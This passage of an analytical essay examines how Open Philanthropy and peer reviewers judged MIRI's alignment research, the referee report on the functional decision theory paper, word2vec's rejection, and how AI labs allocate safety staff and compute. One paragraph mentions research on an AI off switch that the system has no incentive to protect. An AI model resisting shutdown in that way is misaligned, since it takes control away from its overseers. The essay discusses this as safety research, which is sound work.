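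The reviewers didn't use Soares's three labels, so matching their reviews to the labels takes judgement. Of the five published outside reviews, only the review of the theorem-proving paper was clearly favourable. Soares's numbers imply that he expected 0.66 favourable reviews out of the five, so he was about right on how well the papers would do overall but wrong about which one would be reviewed favourably. If exactly one review was going to be favourable, and the reviews were independent, his numbers gave only about a one-in-seven chance that it would be the review of the theorem-proving paper.

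The outside reviewer understood that paper well, though Soares had expected most readers not to, and a few to dismiss it as an attempt to do what Gödel had shown to be impossible. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a nested series of extremely large infinite sets exists. Each generation of a program uses up one set to trust the next generation, so a long enough series supports any chosen number of successors. The reviewer thought this was the first such system in a general-purpose logic, and guessed that about 20 people in the world could start a similar project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself.

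Even this paper didn't convince the advisers that the research mattered for safety. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but expected real AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and so never face the problem it addressed. The other thought it about as promising as other safety research. Soares had predicted this reaction better, giving only a 15% chance that advisers would rate the paper "good" for its importance to AI risk.

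His clearest miss was the online-learning paper. It considers a forecaster who follows the advice of several experts but learns the outcomes after longer and longer delays. If the outcome of step n takes about eⁿ steps to arrive, the forecaster knows only six outcomes after a thousand steps, too few to tell which expert is best. The paper therefore assumes that one expert makes the best possible predictions, and gives an algorithm that eventually does as well as that expert.

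Soares wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called this result incorrect. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proofs and said they did not establish the result, but suspected that considerable effort could repair them. For example, the authors had applied a bound to a number that depended on chance, though the bound holds only for a number fixed in advance. They had also asserted without proof that a series of random quantities formed a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the one before. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, wrote clarifications that confirmed the Markov chain claim, and MIRI added them to the paper. Soares did not mention the bound in his reply, but the reviewer had already suggested a way to fix that problem.

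A gap in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, so the mistake was less serious than it first appears. But correctness should be the easiest thing for a mathematician to predict about his own paper, and one careful outsider noticed a gap that the authors had missed.

The two outside reviewers of this paper also disagreed about facts. One listed a literature on learning with delays and said some of it already covered unbounded delays, while the other knew of no other paper on them. One thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, while the other thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. A panel that happened to include only one of them would have judged the paper's originality differently.

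Soares and the reviewers disagreed partly about what the papers were for, which checking the theorems could not settle. A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* objected that its algorithm ran in doubly exponential time, which makes it useless in practice. Soares replied that the existing models of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all, so even an extremely slow algorithm was progress. An adviser said that good research in this area looked more like a recent fix for a common learning algorithm that had been overestimating how well it would do. Soares agreed that such work was worth doing, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI.

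### Whether the best ideas look obvious

Yudkowsky had also sent his thoughts before the review. He argued that progress in AI safety mainly means becoming clearer about what the problems are. His example was Stuart Armstrong's proposal for giving an AI an off switch that it has no incentive to protect or press. The proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky still considered it valuable because anyone who had studied it would know that the problem was open.

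He expected the techniques that eventually work to have very simple cores, so a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would read the solution and think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought solutions that looked hard came from MIRI "flailing around" for a slightly better understanding of something confusing.

Yudkowsky made this argument before he knew the verdict, and many good ideas do look obvious afterwards. But most results that look easy really are easy and unimportant. The argument also removes most of the value of asking reviewers how difficult a result was, because an easy result may have a simple core and a hard one may mean that MIRI was flailing. By this standard, the theorem-proving paper's technical difficulty isn't to its credit, though reviewers liked that paper best.

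The argument still offers no defence against a reviewer who finds a mistake in a proof or shows that the problem will never arise. The claim that a result is obvious can also be tested. A funder could give the open problem to a few capable graduate students who haven't seen the solution, then wait a week. If none of them solved it, hindsight would have misled the reviewer who thought it would take a day or two. No one appears to have run such a test after the MIRI reviews.

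MIRI also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer conversations, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, an unimpressed review should have changed the funder's mind very little. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that the research is valuable, and that a reviewer would be unimpressed 90% of the time if it is valuable and 95% of the time if it isn't. An unimpressed review then lowers the funder's estimate only to 9.5%, while an admiring one raises it to about 18%. If the reviewer would be unimpressed equally often in both cases, the review would provide no information. A sceptic would put the 90% and 95% figures further apart, because the outside reviewer of the theorem-proving paper showed that an expert could recognise good work by MIRI from the paper alone.

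MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and most of the criticisms as reasonable. It suggested that its explanations might be weak, or that the papers' importance might be hard to judge from the papers alone. In an online discussion after the grant, a critic struggled to imagine a fairer review and said that blaming reviewers for not understanding made MIRI seem more like "a mystical tradition than a research group".

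Soares replied that the papers sent to the outside reviewers probably didn't suit the exercise. He had told Beckstead that the online-learning paper was unlikely to impress outsiders by itself. Open Philanthropy took this as a warning about the outside reviews, but he had meant that the papers were a poor measure of MIRI's technical ability. MIRI was interested in how hard it was to combine the obvious methods in *Inductive Coherence* and the online-learning paper. Soares also admitted that he had communicated badly. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, and Soares discovered that Dewey had misunderstood many of the ideas. If Open Philanthropy had asked for that summary in the first week, both of them might have spent the remaining hours better.

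### Dewey's estimate

In 2017, before Open Philanthropy's next grant, Dewey published his own view of highly reliable agent design. He said that colleagues and MIRI staff disagreed with parts of it, and that he expected some of it to be mistaken. He preferred publishing an imperfect account that others could correct to revising it further in private.

He summarized MIRI's case as follows. Advanced AI will have an enormous effect, and at some point people may be unable to intervene. If designers don't understand how such a system should reason, they will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could lead to catastrophe, so they should start by understanding reasoning itself. Soares mostly accepted this summary, but compared the mistakes he had in mind to an early decision about how the C programming language stores text, which looked minor but caused security flaws for decades.

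Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying. But he could not find a case where a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He estimated a chance of about 20% that the research would significantly help people build aligned systems if it matured while little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought other approaches could produce aligned systems, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

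He also counted it against the research that few AI researchers supported it, and that even some who took the risks seriously did not. He doubted that this was mainly due to prejudice against MIRI's position outside universities or its unusual writing style, because most of the reviewers had described the papers accurately and thoughtfully.

Dewey's own view of MIRI's work on decision theory is the best counterexample. He was fairly sure that the work was a significant advance in philosophy, mostly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously. It had won few supporters among professional philosophers, but he kept his favourable opinion and blamed social dynamics and poor communication for the lack of support. He knew that this looked inconsistent. His defence was that he had a few informed judges who vouched for the work in philosophy but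 had none for highly reliable agent design.

Dewey thought a 10% chance was enough reason to continue some of the research, particularly since few other funders would support it. But he believed MIRI was already about the right size for that, and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### One admired reviewer and $3.75 million

Meanwhile, MIRI had released the paper *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. For example, a share in the statement that a particular digit of π is 7 pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the probability the reasoner gives the statement. The prices meet the paper's standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

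Suppose the reasoner priced every such share at 50 cents, and a tenth of the digits turned out to be 7s. A trader could keep selling the shares indefinitely, gaining an average of 40 cents on each. To prevent this, the prices have to approach 10 cents for digits that nobody has computed yet. The same condition makes prices consistent with logic. For example, if two statements can't both be true, the prices of their shares can't keep adding up to more than $1. The paper provides an algorithm that meets the standard but is far too slow to use.

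The result combined two things MIRI had previously achieved separately. *Inductive Coherence* respected logical relations between statements, and the online-learning paper picked up patterns in which statements were true. MIRI said that both papers had led directly to the result. One of the 2016 advisers had noticed that the two kinds of good reasoning seemed difficult to reconcile, and could imagine something more exciting coming of that. But most reviewers judged the papers as separate results, and may have undervalued them because they hadn't seen the later result.

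In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. One main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. Both the field generally and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered the researcher outstanding. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had found nobody of comparable standing who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work.

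The review wasn't the only reason for the grant, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it wouldn't generally offer a laboratory a comparable grant on that basis alone. It still valued MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive perspective and history in the field, and the values the two organisations shared. It had also made several more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research, but it had become more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable, and a funder that practises hits-based giving can make a grant on that basis.

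According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the money also depended on whether MIRI could raise an equal amount from other donors. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's budget, to keep the organisation from relying on it too heavily.

One could use the numbers above to defend this single reviewer's influence. If reviewers are usually unimpressed whatever the quality of the work, one admiring review is stronger evidence than several indifferent ones. But a funder that keeps asking people will eventually find someone who admires almost anything, and Open Philanthropy didn't say in its announcement how many others it had asked about logical induction. It also didn't name the reviewer or quote the review, so outsiders can't check the most influential opinion in the case as they can check the reviews from 2016. Praise for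 the mathematics also wouldn't answer the advisers' main doubt, which was whether such mathematics would make AI safer.

### A committee that averaged budgets

For its next two grants, Open Philanthropy used a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that a single programme officer had previously recommended such grants. As its largest grantees in the effective altruism community grew, Open Philanthropy found it hard to decide how much each should get and to oversee them properly. It hoped more judges would make the decisions less idiosyncratic.

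Committee members read material from the organisations and met to discuss it. Each member then voted on how to divide a set budget among several grantees, with the option of saving part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the size of each grant. It chose this method over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement.

As in the S-Process, one enthusiast could get an organisation some money even if everyone else was against it. If one of five members voted to give it $5 million and the other four voted to give it nothing, it would get $1 million. The committee's method therefore kept some of the champion rule's advantage, but the enthusiast's influence was proportional to her share of the votes.

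Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists the 2019 grant as $2,652,500 over two years, including an addition that November. Open Philanthropy lists the 2020 grant as $7,703,750, but Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists it as $6,243,750. Good Ventures is the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, Open Philanthropy's main donors. According to MIRI (2020), Open Philanthropy had planned to get the other $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency trading platform. Open Philanthropy later decided against the partnership and found the money elsewhere, so MIRI's grant remained $7.7 million.

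MIRI expected this grant and the rest of the 2019 grant to provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had usually treated 50% as its limit.

Open Philanthropy published less explanation as its grants grew. In 2016 it planned a more thorough reassessment within about two years, and said that renewing support then would probably require a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive machine learning results, or some other new benefit. On its pages for the 2019 and 2020 grants, it said only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee had set the amount. The members' votes aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether they all moderately favoured MIRI or whether one or two of them wanted to give it a great deal.

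The committee clearly didn't prevent large grants to an unconventional organisation whose work reviewers had disliked. But this case doesn't show that committees are more generous than programme officers, because the committee decided later, when MIRI was larger, and perhaps had more to spend. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two specialist teams.

### What became of the research

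Ten months after MIRI's largest grant, its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported disappointingly limited progress on the research that had most excited its leaders, new directions that they had started in 2017. Soares was blunter in the *LessWrong* post *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), where he said the directions had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as MIRI's main effort.

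MIRI's leaders said its new research directions had mostly failed, but this doesn't vindicate the 2016 reviewers, who had judged different research. MIRI staff explained that agent foundations work was continuing, and the 2020 announcement listed a theory by Kosoy and Alex Appel among MIRI's most interesting public research that year. The failure does show a weakness in using past results to decide on general support. Open Philanthropy increased its funding in 2017 partly because of logical induction, while MIRI was shifting much of its effort to other research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also gives its biologists freedom to change direction, which seems to have produced both more successes and more failures.

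In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI said that it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and that its new priority was communication and policy. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that progress had been far too slow to prevent disaster, and that extinction was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. When Roko (2024) asked on a forum what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team replied that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

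Running out of time doesn't show that MIRI chose the wrong approach or that the research was never worth funding. Its leaders had always thought the problem extremely hard, and they may equally have been right about what was needed but unable to do it quickly enough. In 2016 Soares had suggested that one of his main disagreements with the advisers was about whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. The advisers' doubts about this look sound so far, because companies went on building their most capable systems with deep learning and didn't change course because of any theory of ideal reasoning.

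Not all MIRI employees regard the earlier work as a failure. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This is weak evidence, because the employee was giving a personal opinion while defending a request for donations. Someone could check part of the claim by asking researchers unconnected to MIRI which of those ideas they use and whether they would have reached them without the team's work.

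## Rejected papers and what their rejection shows

Editors seldom publish their reasons for rejecting a paper, so most stories about wrongly rejected work come from the authors. One rejection is better documented. MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sent a philosophy journal a paper on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. After the editors rejected it, a referee, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He explained why he thinks the theory is wrong, and separately why he had not recommended publishing the paper as it stood.

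### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a blackmailer with information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim's behaviour perfectly and runs the program only if she expects to be paid. The victim receives the blackmail letter and has to decide whether to pay.

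She should pay according to both standard theories. Under causal decision theory, the best act is the one with the best effects, and under evidential decision theory, it is the one she would be most glad to learn she had performed. The program is already running, so on either theory losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million.

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a choice as the output of a procedure, much as 7,336 is the output of a calculator that adds 6,288 and 1,048. Two working calculators will give the same sum, though neither affects the other. An accurate predictor's prediction will match the victim's choice in the same way, because the predictor has in effect worked out her procedure in advance. Under FDT, the victim should choose whichever output of her procedure would have the best results. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and she loses $1,000, but if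 it is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees that and never sends the letter. She should therefore refuse, even after receiving the letter.

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a victim who follows FDT never gets a letter. If the blackmailer sometimes wrongly expects payment, someone who always refuses loses, on average, $1 million times the chance of that mistake, while someone who always pays loses $1,000. Refusing is then the better policy if the chance is below 0.1%.

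FDT leads to a similar choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that philosophers have argued about since 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. A second, opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An agent following causal decision theory takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in them. An agent following FDT takes only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff under FDT is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

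Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box, but FDT doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. A simple version of evidential decision theory advises against smoking, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. FDT allows it, because the lesion isn't based on a prediction of anyone's choice.

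### Why the referee thought the theory was wrong

Schwarz calls FDT's advice about blackmail "insane". In his version, the victim can escape ruin by paying $1 once, and she is certain never to face such a situation again, so refusing can't deter anybody. She might have avoided blackmail by being the kind of person who refuses, but she is already being blackmailed. He admits that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

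Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the argument that people who follow FDT end up better off. Schwarz replies that whether they do depends on whom one compares. Suppose 10,000 people who always pay and 10,000 who always refuse face a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment 0.05% of the time. The payers all get blackmail letters and lose $1,000 each. About five of the refusers get letters and lose $1 million each, so the average refuser loses only $500. But among people who hold a letter, the payers lose $1,000 each and the refusers lose $1 million each. Yudkowsky and Soares think the average over everybody shows which choice is rational. Schwarz grants that an engineer designing an agent should care about that average, but he doesn't think it tells someone with a letter what to do.

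He also gives an example in which he thinks FDT does worse even over a lifetime. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he prefers a miserable life to none. Under FDT he should therefore have children, although he already exists and could decline. A defender could answer that the comparison is unfair, because a man whose father had followed causal decision theory would probably not exist either.

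Schwarz would rather build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares about other people, or is proud enough to ruin a blackmailer even when doing so hurts the agent itself. Such an agent would also refuse to pay, and refusing would be rational by ordinary standards. This works for blackmail by changing what the agent wants, but Yudkowsky and Soares were asking what an agent should do given what it already wants.

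None of this was his reason for advising against publication. He wrote that he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers either.

### Why he did not recommend the paper as it stood

Schwarz thinks a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thinks this one met only the first standard.

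Schwarz complained that the paper was inconsistent about what the agent is supposed to imagine. Much of it suggested that she should ask what would happen if she performed each act. But causal decision theorists ask that too, and they get a different answer. If a box is visibly empty, they say that someone who took only that box would get nothing. The problem is worse in the blackmail case, where under FDT the victim evaluates refusing by imagining that no letter arrives. She would then have nothing to refuse, so she can't be imagining that she performs the act. Schwarz suggested that the paper say consistently that the agent imagines her decision procedure giving a certain output, and drop the claims about what would happen if she acted.

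His most serious objection concerned impossible suppositions. A fixed procedure gives only one output for a given input, just as 6,288 and 1,048 have only one sum. An agent whose procedure outputs "refuse" must therefore suppose a mathematical falsehood to consider what would happen if it had output "pay". Mathematicians often suppose falsehoods, but usually to derive a contradiction and reject the supposition. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent reasoned like this about Newcomb's problem, she could conclude both that the opaque box would be empty and that it would contain a million dollars.

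FDT therefore needs a rule for deciding which consequences of an impossible supposition to accept, and the paper didn't provide one. Its absence could also affect the theory's advice. If the agent imagines her procedure giving a different answer to one problem, she needs to know whether its answers to other problems change too. If they do, FDT might recommend an act in one situation because a different act would be useful somewhere else.

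Yudkowsky and Soares had already called this gap the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They considered the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason about unproved conjectures that may be false. But a mathematician doesn't yet know whether such a conjecture is false. MIRI acknowledged this difference, noting that logical induction assigns reasonable probabilities to conjectures but doesn't show how to calculate the value of inconsistent situations. The referee and the authors agreed about what was missing but disagreed about whether the theory was worth publishing without it.

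Schwarz wrote that FDT closely resembled earlier proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and that the paper mentioned neither. The public version lists Gauthier, but not Fisher, among writers with similar ideas, so Schwarz may have refereed a different version. He also found the paper's criticisms of rival theories "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". One criticism was that someone who follows evidential decision theory and is certain of doing something must do it. Schwarz thought this relied on a doubtful treatment of events with zero probability.

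The paper had already been through one round of revisions. Schwarz recommended another major round and thought a few more might have made it publishable. The editors rejected it, which he found understandable because highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He mainly blamed the presentation, which he thought could have been clearer and more accurate, and denied that the editors rejected the paper because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders.

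Outsiders can't tell whether his dislike of the theory made him look harder for faults, but they can check many of his objections against the paper. The most important one concerns a gap that its authors admitted. The public version does have careless mistakes. It gives the result of the same calculation in Newcomb's problem as $999,000 in one place and $990,000 in another. It also says a blackmail victim should pay if the chance of the blackmailer's mistake is 0.011%. By the paper's own reasoning she should refuse, since refusing would cost only $110 on average. The authors probably meant 0.11%.

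### What defenders replied

One reader commented on the blog that Schwarz had imagined impossible situations. If predictors never make mistakes, nobody who refuses blackmail will ever get a letter, so refusing never turns out badly. Schwarz answered that his predictors were very reliable but could be wrong. Another reader passed on a popular reply from the forum *LessWrong* that a person holding a letter can't assume she is real. She may be only a possibility that the blackmailer is considering, and her decision helps determine whether she is real. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and saw no argument for why the point should matter to a rational choice.

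These replies defend FDT's advice but don't affect his reasons for recommending major revisions. A reader could think refusing is obviously right and still agree that the paper doesn't explain how to reason from an impossible supposition.

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, at the suggestion of Carl Shulman. He described a person who must take one of two boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death. The right box is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb there after predicting that the person would take the right box. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends the left box, even though the person can see the bomb and knows it will kill her. He thinks any acceptable theory must tell people to take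 the better outcome when they are certain what each choice will bring.

MacAskill also argued that FDT often doesn't recommend what its supporters want. Suppose a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anyone's decision procedure, so FDT would seem to count her guess as merely correlated with the player's choice and recommend taking both boxes. He wrote that without an account of which predictions depend on the procedure, FDT is less a theory than a "promissory note".

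Someone who appears to be Abram Demski, and who had seen a draft, replied that FDT was a name for a family of theories and that its vagueness was "partly by design". He thought an older member of the family, updateless decision theory, made the point more clearly. It tells an agent to follow the policy with the highest expected value according to her beliefs before she observed anything. By those beliefs, a policy of choosing left saves $100 and carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, which is worth it unless she values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. On this view, anyone who starts the story after she has seen the bomb leaves out the far more likely outcomes in which the policy did well.

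Demski's reply makes the theory's goal clearer, but it also supports Schwarz's complaint about the paper. If the authors meant FDT to cover several theories, a referee had good reason to say he could not tell exactly what it recommended.

MacAskill suggested that the two sides were answering different questions. Causal decision theory is about which acts are best, while much of the case for FDT is about which decision procedure it is best to have. A causal decision theorist can say that it is good to be someone who refuses blackmail, even though refusing is a mistake once a letter has arrived. Schwarz made a similar point in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022). He thought that if a person could bind her future self to taking one box, and could do it before the predictor made a prediction, she should. When she later took one box, she would only be carrying out the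 plan, not making a decision.

Stated like this, the disagreement is much smaller, but it remains. Schwarz doubts that people should bind themselves when they don't know which problems they will face. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Everyone now takes both boxes, but those who would originally have taken one box get only $1,000, while the others get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair because they punish an agent for her behaviour in a different problem, though they admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. One commenter answered more practically that people often decide whether to trust someone by predicting how she will behave, but seldom meet demons who punish trustworthiness. Schwarz replied that real people also care about honesty and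 about others, so explaining why they keep their word may not require FDT.

The argument was still going in 2026, when a philosophy writer published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. It has gone on so long that an editor would be unwise to accept or reject a paper on this subject mainly because of a referee's opinion of its conclusion.

### The version that a journal accepted

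A different paper on FDT did pass peer review. According to MIRI's *New paper*, Yudkowsky and Soares drafted their paper first and made it much shorter after feedback from philosophers. Some of the cut material became the basis of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which presents FDT and new counterexamples to its rivals in 30 pages of *The Journal of Philosophy*. The journal had accepted a revised version by November 2019, about a year after Schwarz published his report.

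The acceptance of *Cheating Death in Damascus* is evidence against the view that academic philosophers simply refuse to consider FDT, but it doesn't show that the earlier rejection was wrong. The two papers had different referees and probably went to different journals. Ben Levinstein, who co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*, is an academic decision theorist and may have known better how to write for other philosophers. The accepted paper also concentrated on comparing what the theories recommend, while the rejected paper dealt more with how FDT works, where Schwarz found the largest gap.

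The 2017 abstract, which MIRI quoted, said that both leading theories "face fatal counterexamples", whereas the journal abstract says only that they face counterexamples. Schwarz had objected to similar overstatement in the other paper, because many supporters of each theory don't accept that there is any case where it fails. Outsiders can't tell whether a referee asked for this small change or the authors made it on their own.

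Yudkowsky and Soares's paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal, but it is free online, and people have read it and argued about it for years. The rejection probably lowered their standing somewhat among philosophers but lost them very few readers.

### word2vec

One well-known rejected paper in machine learning was plainly valuable. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and three colleagues at Google submitted *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* to the first ICLR conference. The paper introduced word2vec, a fast method for turning each word into a list of numbers by training a simple model to predict words from their neighbours. The numbers capture some of the words' meaning. For example, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" usually gives a list whose closest match is "queen".

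The conference rejected the paper for its main programme, although Mikolov later said it accepted about 70% of submissions. The paper went into a workshop instead. NIPS accepted a follow-up paper the same year and gave it the Test of Time Award in 2023. Other researchers have since cited the rejected paper tens of thousands of times.

In the public reviews, one reviewer found the experiments convincing but thought the models were less original than the paper suggested, since other researchers had already introduced similar ones. The reviewer may well have been right, but the method was valuable mainly because it was simple and fast enough for anyone to use on enormous amounts of text. A reviewer who focuses on originality can easily underrate simplicity and speed.

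Other researchers could also judge word2vec without the conference's help, by downloading the code and seeing within a day whether it improved their own systems. There is no such quick test for a theory of ideal decision-making. The word2vec authors also had jobs at Google and could continue their work despite the rejection.

### Counting the rejections that nobody remembers

Stories about rejected papers that later proved valuable don't show how often reviewers are wrong, though people often tell them to show that reviewers can't recognise new ideas. Suppose reviewers reject 100 unusual ideas and 3 of them later prove valuable. Everybody hears about those 3 and forgets the other 97. Someone who has heard only the 3 stories will think reviewers are wrong every time they reject an unusual idea, when they were wrong 3% of the time.

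But the 3% figure may also make the reviewers look better than they are. Suppose they accepted 10 other ideas, of which 5 proved valuable. In that case, they rejected 3 of the 8 valuable ideas, or 38%, even though 97% of their rejections were right.

Which figure matters depends on how much a good idea is worth, as with Sah and Stiglitz's rules. If backing an idea costs 1 unit, backing all 100 rejected ideas would have been worthwhile only if the 3 good ones were worth more than about 33 units each on average.

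A count of later successes also misses authors who gave up after the rejection. If they had another 3 valuable ideas among them, the true error rate was 6%. These losses are probably most common among people without a salary or an institution, so any count based on later publications will understate how often reviewers wrongly reject independent work.

### A thousand medical manuscripts

The best way to avoid selective memory is to follow every submission, accepted or rejected. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero did this for 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted about 6%, but 808 were eventually published, there or elsewhere. Siler and colleagues compared how often these 808 were cited.

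The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited articles, 12 of them without sending them to outside reviewers. Yet Siler and colleagues concluded that editors and reviewers had generally made good decisions. For example, manuscripts that editors rejected immediately later received fewer citations, on average, than those rejected after outside review.

The journals accepted only about 60 manuscripts. If they had drawn lots among the 808 that eventually appeared, they would still have missed all of the top 14 about one time in three, so missing them doesn't show that the journals were worse than chance at finding the most influential work. It does suggest that they weren't very good at it, because if each of the 14 had had a one-in-three chance of acceptance, the journals would have missed them all less than once in 200 tries.

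As at NIPS in 2014, reviewers seem to have been more useful for removing weak work than for finding the best.

The medical sample is limited as evidence about unconventional research, because a highly cited clinical study may be large, timely and entirely conventional. Publication in a leading journal also attracts citations, which makes the papers those journals accepted look better. About a fifth of the manuscripts were never published anywhere and have no citations to count, so Siler and colleagues couldn't tell whether any of those rejections was a mistake.

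### Telling a wrong rejection from a useful one

When a rejected paper later succeeds, the rejection may be part of the reason. For example, a referee finds a gap, the authors fill it, and a second journal accepts the improved paper. The authors may remember only that the first journal turned them down. Checking whether the rejection helped requires knowing what the reviewers objected to and whether the authors changed it.

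When a rejected paper later succeeds, the rejection was probably wrong if the authors changed almost nothing and later evidence contradicts the reviewers' main objection, and probably right if the successful version does what the reviewers asked for. In 2016 one of MIRI's reviewers found faults in the proofs of its online-learning paper, and the authors added clarifications. If a journal had rejected the first version and accepted the corrected one, it would make little sense to call that a failure of peer review.

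Many cases fall in between. Word2vec's reviewer may have been right that similar models already existed, but the method's later success shows that this objection deserved much less weight than the method's usefulness. The objection to FDT about impossible suppositions still stands. If somebody eventually solves that problem and the theory proves valuable, that would vindicate Yudkowsky and Soares's idea, but Schwarz would still have been right that their paper left out something essential.

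The 12 medical articles that editors rejected immediately are stronger evidence of error, because the authors had no outside reviewers' reports from those journals. But the authors may still have improved the manuscripts before submitting them elsewhere, and the journals that accepted them may have asked for changes.

A fairer test would be to give the rejected version and the later one to new reviewers who know nothing about the paper's history. If they clearly preferred the later version, the revisions helped, though the authors might have made some of them even without the rejection. If they liked both equally, the rejection mostly caused delay. Somebody could try this on papers that ICLR rejected and that later succeeded elsewhere, including papers on AI safety.

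## How AI laboratories judge their own researchers' work

At a company that employs safety researchers, managers decide which research gets staff and compute, and internal reviewers decide which results the researchers may publish. Outsiders seldom see either decision. If the reviewers block publication of a project's results, only the company learns from them.

AI companies disclose little about how they choose which projects to support and which papers to release. They announce new teams and publish finished papers, but they don't usually list the projects they turned down, the compute each team received or the papers they held back. Outsiders mostly rely on leaked emails, reporters' unnamed sources and people who have resigned. Former employees know how the company works, but many of them left because they were unhappy, and researchers who are satisfied with the process have little reason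 to talk to reporters.

### Staff and compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's promise was unusually specific, but the company doesn't appear to have published how much compute the team used, so outsiders can't check whether it kept the promise.

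Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told the magazine that only about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. This is one former employee's count and depends on whose work he thought qualified. It also doesn't show that managers wanted fewer safety researchers, because people can leave even if the company wants to keep their team. A clearer case of a management decision came in October 2024, when Miles Brundage said that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led and moving its staff to other teams, as Fortune (2024) reported.

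Other companies have moved people away from long-term research unrelated to safety. Former employees of Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory, FAIR, told Fortune (2025) that it was "dying a slow death" as the company put commercial teams first. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 team within a year, although their system for predicting the shapes of proteins had led to a Nobel Prize. Some went to Gemini, Google's main AI model, and others to subjects such as genomics and nuclear fusion. That may have been sensible, since AlphaFold2 was finished, but a safety researcher with a ten-year programme can't count on past success to keep her staff.

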